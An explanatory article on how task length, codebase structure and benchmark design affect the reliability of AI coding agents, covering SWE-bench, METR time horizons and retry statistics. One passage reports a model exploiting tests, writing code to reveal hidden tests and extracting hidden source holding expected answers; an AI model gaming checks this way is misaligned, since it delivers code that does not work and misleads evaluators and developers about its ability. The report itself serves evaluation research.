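# How task difficulty and context affect the reliability of AI coding assistants

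## What coding assistants do and what it means for them to be reliable

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model (a system that predicts text, including code, from the text before it) to write or change software. Assistants come in three forms, which differ mostly in how much happens before a person looks at the result. Line completion suggests the next few words or lines while a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores each suggestion. A chat assistant answers questions and writes pieces of code in a conversation. The developer copies the code into the project, runs it, and returns with the error message if it fails. A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on its own, repeating these steps until it reports that the task is finished.

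Reliability matters most when a coding assistant works as an agent. A developer can dismiss a bad completion at a glance, but a bad agent run can waste an afternoon, because the agent may take thirty more steps based on a wrong guess at the third step before anybody reads the result.

### One small bug, from report to patch

Django is a toolkit for building websites in Python. Its floatformat feature rounds numbers for display, and at one point it lost digits from numbers of Python's Decimal type, which is meant to preserve them. Someone reported the bug in what developers call an issue, and the human fix changed one line. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) followed two agents as they worked on this bug.

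Each agent started with the text of the issue and a copy of Django's repository, which stores the project's files and their history. The repository has roughly 400,000 lines of code, and the bug was in one of them. The agent that ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, first browsed the code to find floatformat. It then reproduced the bug so that it had a failure to compare against, made a single edit, did several rounds of checks, and submitted the fix. This took 37 actions, and the fix was correct.

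An agent submits a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. A patch groups its edits into hunks, which are continuous blocks of edited lines. A one-line fix has one hunk, while a change that touches four places in three files has at least four. In ordinary work, the patch would then go into a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and either merge or reject. Before deciding, they usually run the project's tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the outputs.

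The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the framework (also "scaffold" or "harness"), turns that text into actions. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either a tool call or a reply. If the model generates a tool call, such as a search for the word "floatformat", the framework runs the search and shows the model the output, and the model picks the next action. The loop can be simple. The one in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research institute's account of how it tests models on bug fixes, offers little beyond a command line and two tools for editing files. The framework passes the full history back to the model at every turn, so the text to process grows with each step, and frameworks for long tasks need a way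 to manage it.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that these phases blend together. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information, and the user gets back "something it believes works". The model may base its judgment that the task is complete on thorough testing or on nothing at all.

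The other agent shows how wide that range is. It used the same framework with GPT-4, a much older OpenAI model, and also found the correct file. But it then edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors (text that Python can't parse), and never ran the project's test suite. It took 36 actions, one fewer than the successful run. The two attempts look equivalent by step count, but they differ in their trajectories, the full records of actions and responses. Three of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied failed on this one-line fix.

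### How a past bug becomes a scored task

The floatformat bug is also a test question in SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. They saw that a pull request that fixed a bug already contains what a test question needs: a description of the problem, the code before the fix, a correct solution, and tests that distinguish the broken version from the repaired one.

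SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests. The first filter kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. The second filter ran the tests for each candidate before and after applying the human fix, and removed every case in which no test went from failing to passing. It also removed tasks whose tests call a function that the fix itself introduced, because neither a person nor a model could guess what the original developer would name it. This left 2,294 tasks.

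The model receives the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix. It doesn't receive the new tests or the human solution, which serves as the reference patch. It sees only the issue comments posted before the human developer first committed code, because later ones could contain hints. After the model produces its patch, a grading script resets the repository, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests.

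A patch must pass every test on two lists to count as a success. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and should still pass, so they check whether the patch broke something else. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated feature scores zero, as does a patch that the script can't apply. The success rate is the share of tasks whose patch passes every test.

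The median issue is 140 words long, and the median reference patch changes around 15 lines in a single function, in a codebase of nearly 1,900 files. Typically, one fail-to-pass test checks the repair, and 51 pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, but it had to write each patch in one go from a handful of files picked by a search program, rather than working in a loop.

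Most later results use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Epoch AI runs 484 of them without network access and deletes each repository's history after the issue, since a model could otherwise look up the human answer there. Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Disputes over particular tasks don't undermine the benchmark's design, which measures success with tests the agent never saw rather than relying on the agent's claim to have finished.

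### Reliability is not the average

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, and the leading agents' averages have risen far above 1.96%. Willison, a working programmer, reports in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first model with which Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, generally produced the right result by default. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark that tests whether a change is fit to merge, the top scores in October 2026 were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These are weighted rubric scores, not shares of tasks solved, and Cognition sells its own coding agent. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since.

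An average like this depends on the set of tasks as much as on the model. In the results that accompany Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, scores 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4. Developers should probably expect neither score in their own work, because their tasks come from neither set.

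Reliability is the probability, p, that an assistant succeeds at a particular task in a particular context. Success means meeting a stated standard, such as passing hidden tests. Context includes the repository, the instructions, the framework and anything else the model has to work with. An agent might have p = 0.98 for renaming a function across a small project and p = 0.05 for repairing a race condition in a large one. Its average success rate would be a poor estimate of p for either task.

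Reliability has to be a probability because the same agent does not always produce the same result on the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best runs. Models normally pick each token (a word or piece of a word) with some randomness, but setting that randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because the hardware and software that run the model add their own. Two runs on one task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small difference then grew into a different approach to the bug.

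Two agents can have the same overall score but differ greatly in how consistently they solve each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) begins its case for measuring reliability separately with this point. Suppose agent A always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 30, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both average 70%. The paper measures consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task. A scores 1, the maximum, and B scores 0.16. A developer can learn which 30 tasks not to give A, but must be equally suspicious of every result from B because each task is equally likely to fail.

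An agent that fails at everything is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent reliable in the sense of p. Rabanser and colleagues also treat two other things as part of reliability: whether an agent withstands small changes in wording or surroundings, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains on these measures.

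### Repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Benchmark papers call the corresponding scores pass@k and pass^k, respectively. For p = 0.7 and k = 5, the two probabilities are 99.8% and 16.8%.

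The two figures are far apart for one agent on one task, but both are correct, and they are useful for different purposes. The 99.8% figure is useful only if someone can tell which of the five attempts is correct. A benchmark has hidden tests for this, but a developer with a new bug usually doesn't and has to read five patches. The 16.8% figure matters to someone who wants to run the agent unattended and have it work every time.

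The formulas hold only for a single task or for tasks that share the same p. Real tasks differ in p, so using a benchmark average in its place gives wrong results. Agent A, for example, averages 0.7, so the formulas predict that it will succeed at least once on 99.8% of tasks and every time on 16.8%. Both figures are actually 70%, because the agent always succeeds on 70 of the tasks and always fails on the other 30. Whenever p varies between tasks, using the average overstates how much retries help and understates how consistent the agent is.

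Data from Bjarnason and colleagues show how large the error gets. They calculated the probabilities for each task separately, then averaged them across tasks. If c of a task's ten runs succeeded, five runs picked at random from the ten include at least one success with probability 1 − C(10 − c, 5)/C(10, 5), and all succeed with probability C(c, 5)/C(10, 5), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n. The table compares their results for two openly available models with what the simple formulas give for the average success rate.

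| Model | Average success, one attempt | At least one success in five: measured | Same, from the average | Five successes in five: measured | Same, from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

Devstral-2 looks much more like agent A than agent B. Over five attempts at each task, it solves about 49% of the tasks every time and about 24% never, and the outcome for the other 27% or so depends on the run. Neither model is close to the current frontier, so the exact shares won't apply to the strongest models. But *SWE Atlas*, a 2026 benchmark that tests coding agents on more than bug fixes, also found that outcomes often vary between runs. Scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three trials rather than at least one.

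The average does belong in the formula in one case, when a developer hands over five different tasks, each drawn at random from the same mix. The chance that all five are done correctly is then 0.7^5, or 16.8%, for both agent A and agent B. But a day's tasks are rarely random draws. Five tasks from one project share a codebase, and often one person's way of writing instructions, so successes and failures tend to cluster.

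## How success falls as tasks get longer

To estimate p for a task, a developer needs some feature of it that they can see before handing it over. The best-studied candidate is length, the time a skilled person would need for the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used length to define a measure of ability called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

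In this definition, a task's length is the time it takes a person. The model's own working time doesn't count, so a model with a one-hour horizon might spend four minutes or three hours on a one-hour task.

### Timing people, running models, fitting a curve

METR starts with a set of tasks, originally 170, that a program can score. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 are mostly software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules.

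METR then times people on the tasks. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals with about five years of experience on average, who worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. Across the whole set, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. Leaving out the failed attempts probably makes the recorded lengths of long tasks too short, because more than half of the attempts at these tasks often fail and the successful ones tend to be the quicker ones. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

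Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's success rate on tasks of length t, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length from 10 minutes to 20 changes the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from 5 hours to 10.

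The same formula is easier to use by hand when written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β).

### A worked example from early 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in METR's results in early 2025. Its figures are now out of date, but they make a convenient example because the arithmetic is simple. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reports that the model's time horizon was 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

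These two numbers determine the slope, β. The ratio 59/15 is 3.93, so 4^(1/β) = 3.93 and β is 1.01. Rounding β to 1 simplifies the formula to p = h/(h + t). The predicted success rate is then 59/(59 + 240), or about 20%, on a four-hour task and 86% on a ten-minute task.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, a developer who wants four out of five tasks done correctly should expect to limit it to tasks of 10 to 15 minutes.

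Stricter standards shorten the horizon much further. By the formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 99% horizon is 59/99 of a minute, or about 36 seconds, but this is an extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues say they can't confidently measure horizons at 95% or above, because doing so would require a very large set of tasks with almost no errors. At that level, a few tasks with faulty tests would spoil the estimate.

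### A constant chance of failure

The logistic curve is a convenient shape for the data, and it offers no explanation of why agents fail more on longer tasks. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve that comes with one. Suppose that a task is a long series of steps, that failing any step fails the task, and that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

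p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing two in a row, so being able to do one-day tasks doesn't mean it can do two-day tasks as reliably.

This curve has no separate slope parameter, so the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that gives 19 minutes instead of the 15 that METR reported. The predicted success rate on a four-hour task is 2^(−240/59), or about 6%. The table compares the two curves for this model.

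| Length of task in human time | Logistic curve, slope 1 | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 24% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

Ord's curve and METR's logistic curve give similar predictions for tasks of up to about two hours, but they diverge quickly after that, and the published evidence doesn't show which is right. Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fits about as well overall as the logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others. He prefers his curve because it needs one number per model, while the logistic curve needs two, and he calls for a formal statistical comparison. The reported 80% horizon of 15 minutes can't be used to choose between the curves because METR calculated it from the logistic curve.

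The seven eight-hour research problems, all of one kind, evidently can't show which curve is right, even though the two predictions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ there by a factor of about 30. It succeeded in 4% of its runs, which lies between the two. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, succeeded in 40%, where a logistic curve with a slope of 1 predicts 19% and a constant chance of failure predicts 5%. These results do show that a model can be much better or worse at a particular kind of task than its horizon suggests.

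Data from outside METR gives some support to Ord's curve. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tested exponential decay on 50 puzzles that need both mathematics and programming. They grouped the puzzles by how long the fastest human solvers took, and the curve accounted for most of the variation between groups, with a median R² of 0.92 (1 is a perfect fit) across 22 model configurations. They call this moderate support, which seems right because grouping averages away much of the scatter.

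Ord's explanation is more doubtful than his curve. If agents failed because of random slips, repeated runs on the same task should often end differently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the about 60% expected if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

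An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour is therefore more like agent A from the previous section, which always solves some tasks and never solves others, than like an agent with a 50% chance of solving each one-hour task. Ord allows for a similar possibility, that some tasks may carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others. The average success rate over such a mixture falls more slowly than a single exponential curve, so his model could hold for each task separately even if it fails for the whole set. But the developer would still need to know which tasks are the risky ones, and couldn't tell that from their length.

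### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Both curves are based on the assumption that longer tasks are always harder, at least on average. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with 26 AI systems on the current version of METR's data, which covers 228 tasks. They kept most of the logistic model but replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend anywhere but never slope downward. They used the same curve for all 26 systems.

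The curve of success against task length was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat for tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI system than a two- or three-minute one.

To check that the bend wasn't noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curve to some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same results.

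A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can reflect a small or a large improvement depending on where it starts. Three-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, so a model that can do half of the first group needs to improve only slightly to do half of the second. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes more improvement, because each doubling in length in that range makes tasks clearly harder. METR's well-known chart plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, so both increases look the same size.

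Actual models have made both jumps. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimated horizons, including 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Most of that tenfold gain fell within the flat stretch, so it was a smaller advance than it looked. The later rise from 40 minutes to several hours can't be discounted this way.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The chart seems to be a good record of how ability has grown, but reading its vertical axis as minutes of work is a problem, at least in the flat stretch.

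In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it. They found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81 on METR's original tasks. This is compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's result, despite the apparent conflict, because those tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours, and a straight line can fit that whole range well while missing a flat stretch in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian have better evidence on whether there is a bend, because they allowed for one and tested it on held-out tasks.

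The stretch may be flat partly because reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer add minutes to the human time without making a task much harder for an agent. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts by human testers and saw that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on these activities in tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. Nobody seems to have tested whether this accounts for the whole stretch.

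On tasks like METR's, a developer needs only a rough guess of how long a job would take. The assistant's chance of success falls little between 5-minute and 25-minute jobs, but it falls a great deal between half-hour and half-day jobs.

### Messy tasks and unfamiliar code

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and only the agent changes their environment. Work in a company often has none of these properties. To estimate how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task "messy" and counted how many each of the longer tasks had. The features include a changing environment, a limited resource that the agent can use up, and the chance of an irreversible early mistake.

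At a given length, each additional messy feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. A one-hour task with five messy features would therefore have a success rate about 24 points lower, on average, than a one-hour task with two. This is a rough average, and messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length. The researchers also chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect and may make it a poor guide to later models.

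Models improved on messy tasks as fast as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. But even the messier half of METR's set is fairly tidy. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 messiness features and none had more than eight, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

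Critics build on this gap. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart shows almost nothing about real work because the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that models there manage much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies, and that the difference was still growing in the autumn of 2026. The messiness results are consistent with Naam's claim, though some of the difference he finds may come from how the companies and METR define a task and judge success. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because the time a task takes humans does predict success well within METR's set, though it is unclear how well it does so for other tasks.

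A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR timed maintainers of one of its own repositories and outside contractors new to the code on five recent issues, which the models could not have seen in training. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and much less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

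Maintainers' times can be misleading. Their easiest issue, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files, took them under five minutes, but a contractor needed 93 minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all now old models, made about 30 attempts in total and never completed it. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. So although a contractor's time predicts an agent's success better than a maintainer's does, it doesn't directly measure what makes a task hard for an agent.

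Five issues are a very small sample, but this may be the most useful result in the paper for working developers, who naturally judge a task's length by how long it would take them. If they know the code well, their estimate will be far too short for METR's scale. A job that takes a maintainer 10 minutes might take a newcomer 100. For a model with a 59-minute horizon and a slope of 1, using the newcomer's time instead of the maintainer's lowers the predicted success rate from 86% to 37%.

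The same problem affects benchmarks that rely on estimated times. The annotators for SWE-bench Verified, the set of screened bug fixes, estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR gave its contractors four tasks that the annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

### Current horizons and the shortage of long tasks

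Horizons are now many times longer than they were in early 2025. GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to its current set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

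The 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With a slope of 1, the lower end would mean success on 40% of eight-hour tasks, and the upper end would mean 89%. That difference would matter a lot in practice, but the data are too imprecise to show which rate is closer to the truth.

METR has too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit on its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show where the upper limit is. Cotra adds that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, and that it more often had to guess how long the long ones take people. Across the whole set, experts estimated 29% of the human times because METR couldn't get valid timings. Adding long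 tasks is expensive because people have to be paid to spend days on each one, and a program often can't score the result.

METR's chart, as Nguyen and Fithian reproduce it, ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts that model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 on five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a public AI research contest. In METR's next survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

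Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs in which the model exploited the test instead of doing the task. In some runs, the model made intermediate submissions containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had run in the same framework.

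The way METR scores cheating can substantially change a model's time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving 40 honestly, cheating on 20 and failing 40. If the cheats count as successes, the success rate is 60% and, with a slope of 1, the horizon is 24 hours. If they count as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is about 11 hours. If METR excludes the cheating runs, 40 of the remaining 80 are successes and the horizon is 16 hours.

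A developer who wants working code has reason to count a cheating run as a failure, because code that games the tests doesn't do the job. Someone who wants to know what the model can do might discard the run, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR believes that the prompts in the framework can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model could get a different time horizon under different instructions.

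## How the shape of a change and the size of a codebase affect success

Maintainers often know roughly which parts of the code a task will require changing, even though they estimate poorly how long a newcomer would need for it. The number of places to edit, how far apart they are and the size of the project all help predict whether an agent will succeed.

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied these features in 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. They used existing attempts from *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), Together AI's public dataset of agent trajectories. Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-Coder-480B made all the attempts in the OpenHands framework. It tried each task 4.8 times on average, with up to 100 steps per attempt.

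The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none, and 17.7% on only some attempts. The result was the same every time on about 82% of tasks, close to the 83% that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. The 82% figure somewhat overstates the agent's consistency, because an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will solve it on four out of four attempts 66% of the time. Even so, success depends much more on which task the agent gets than on luck, so it is worth looking for features that predict which tasks it can solve.

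### Predicting success from 54 numbers

Al-Haque and Johnson described each task with 54 numbers that a program can calculate before any agent attempts the task. Thirteen describe the reference patch. Fourteen describe the repository, such as how many files it has and how deeply its folders are nested. The other 27 describe the prompt, including its length and the number of pronouns per sentence.

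The researchers then trained a prediction program, XGBoost, on 36,615 of the tasks to estimate the probability that the agent would solve a task at least once. The agent did so on 67.5% of tasks. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions such as whether the patch has more than three hunks. Each new tree corrects some of the errors left by earlier ones, and the program combines their results into a probability. The researchers tested the predictions on the 9,154 tasks they had held back.

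The main measure of accuracy was the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that, given one random task the agent solved and one it never solved, the program assigned the solved task the higher probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With all 54 features, the AUC was 0.863, so the program ranked about 86 out of 100 such pairs correctly.

| Features available to the program | Number of features | AUC |
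|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27 | 0.599 |
| Repository only | 14 | 0.839 |
| Patch only | 13 | 0.846 |
| Patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

The AUC only measures ranking, and a program could rank tasks perfectly while giving each one a probability 20 points too high. Al-Haque and Johnson checked for this and found the predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates. The program did less well at predicting the exact share of attempts that would succeed on each task, where the features explained about 41% of the variation.

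Patch features and repository features each predict success well alone, but combining them adds little, so they must carry much of the same information. This is odd, because the repository features contain nothing about the particular bug. A program given only the number of files and folders in a project can apparently predict success almost as well as one given the size and layout of the correct fix.

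### Why scattered edits are hard

To find out which features mattered most, Al-Haque and Johnson calculated SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction's difference from the average. The strongest feature was the number of lines deleted in the reference patch. Its typical effect would move a prediction from the average of 67% down to 58% or up to 76%.

The number of hunks and the average number of unchanged lines between consecutive hunks came next. The number of top-level folders in the repository ranked fourth, typically moving an average prediction from 67% down to 64% or up to 71%. Higher values of all four features lowered the predicted chance of success. For a few tasks with very large gaps between hunks, the gap alone would have lowered an average prediction from 67% to about 15%.

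Changes with more hunks fail more often partly because each hunk is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of finding and correctly editing each hunk, it will complete a change with one hunk 95% of the time, one with four hunks 81% of the time, and one with ten hunks 60% of the time. The tests grade the whole patch, so an agent that gets nine hunks out of ten right usually scores the same as one that gets none right.

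Places in the code that need changing are also harder to find when they are scattered. *XAgent* (Huynh, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A user reported that a chart froze if moving its slider made the program clear and redraw the figure. The report mentioned the function that responds to the slider, and some agents edited that function or the one that sets the slider's value. But the bug was several calls deeper, in a function called delaxes that the report didn't mention. That function removed the slider from the figure without releasing the mouse.

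Searching for such a function by name or topic can be slow in a large project. For the median task in the benchmark that Huynh and colleagues used, the repository contained 5,946 functions, and 128 of them ran when the agent reproduced the bug. Their system, XAgent, also writes a similar script that works correctly and looks for functions that run only in the failing case, which leaves a median of 11.

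Adding this step to a basic agent raised its success rate only from 56.7% to 58.0%, or four more tasks out of 300. If search were the main obstacle, narrowing it this much should have helped far more. The difference could be noise, given how much Bjarnason and colleagues saw scores vary between identical runs. The experiment is also a weak test, because the agent's choice of functions to edit improved only modestly. Still, it suggests that finding the right function isn't the only difficulty in large codebases.

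Human programmers have trouble with scattered changes too. Al-Haque and Johnson took several of their patch features from earlier research on human-written code, which found that widely scattered changes, not simply large ones, are the most likely to introduce bugs.

### An easy task in Pygments and a hard one in Nikola

The agent solved the task with the highest predicted chance of success, 0.997. The task was in Pygments, a library that colors source code for display. Its reference patch was compact and touched two places, and every feature of the patch and the repository raised the prediction.

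The task with the lowest predicted chance of success, 0.013, was in Nikola, a program that generates websites, and the agent failed it. The task's reference patch was only moderately large. Nikola's large number of top-level folders was the second-largest factor lowering the prediction. Al-Haque and Johnson conclude that a moderately scattered change in a repository with many top-level folders is enough to bring the predicted chance of success close to zero.

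Another possible explanation is that they split the data by task, so different tasks from one repository could appear in both the training set and the test set. According to Together AI, 37,221 of the tasks in its dataset come from 124 repositories, an average of 300 each. With 80% of the tasks used for training, the program would typically see about 240 tasks from such a repository before predicting the other 60.

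Repository features are the same, or nearly the same, for every task in a repository, so the program can use them to identify the repository. If the agent failed most Nikola tasks in the training set for any reason, such as an unusual test setup, the program could learn to predict failure for any task with Nikola's number of folders, even if the repository's width had no effect on the agent's success. This would also explain why repository features predict so well without any information about the bug.

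A better test would hold out whole repositories, so the program had to make predictions for projects it had never seen. Until someone does this, the AUC of 0.839 is good evidence that repositories differ in difficulty, but much weaker evidence that size or width makes them difficult.

### Artificial bugs and hindsight

Most of the bugs in this dataset are artificial. About four fifths of the tasks come from a collection that Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-smith*. They damaged working code in several ways, including having a language model rewrite a function and using a program to make random changes, such as removing a loop. They kept each change that broke at least one test. The remaining fifth comes from SWE-Rebench, a collection of real GitHub issues.

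The strongest predictor, the number of lines deleted, is hard to interpret because the field labeled "patch" in SWE-smith contains the change that caused the bug, and the solution is to reverse it. If the bug is a missing 20-line loop, the field lists 20 deleted lines, which the agent has to write back. If Al-Haque and Johnson used this field as it stands, their predictor mostly measures how much code the agent must restore. The finding therefore doesn't show that removing old code is especially risky to delegate.

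The number of hunks has a similar problem. About a fifth of SWE-smith's tasks combine several separate bugs from the same file or folder. Such a task has many hunks because it contains several bugs, so it resembles a list of small repairs more than a single change that affects many places.

The agent also made fewer attempts at each SWE-smith task (four) than at each SWE-Rebench task (eight). Its success rates on a single attempt were similar (58.8% and 57.5%), but it solved 64.9% of the SWE-smith tasks at least once, compared with 73.9% of the SWE-Rebench tasks. A program that predicts whether a task was solved at least once can therefore gain some accuracy just by identifying which collection the task belongs to. This probably isn't the main reason the program predicts well, because its AUC was still about 0.85 when Al-Haque and Johnson had it predict whether at least half of the attempts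 would succeed.

Instructions may still matter despite the low score for prompt features, because these features measure grammar, such as chains of conjunctions and pronouns with several possible meanings, rather than whether the text contains the facts the agent needs. In addition, a language model wrote SWE-smith's issue descriptions from the same kinds of input each time and was told to include code that reproduces the bug. If nearly all the prompts are adequate, differences between them can't explain much. Experiments that vary the wording or remove information are a better guide to how much instructions matter.

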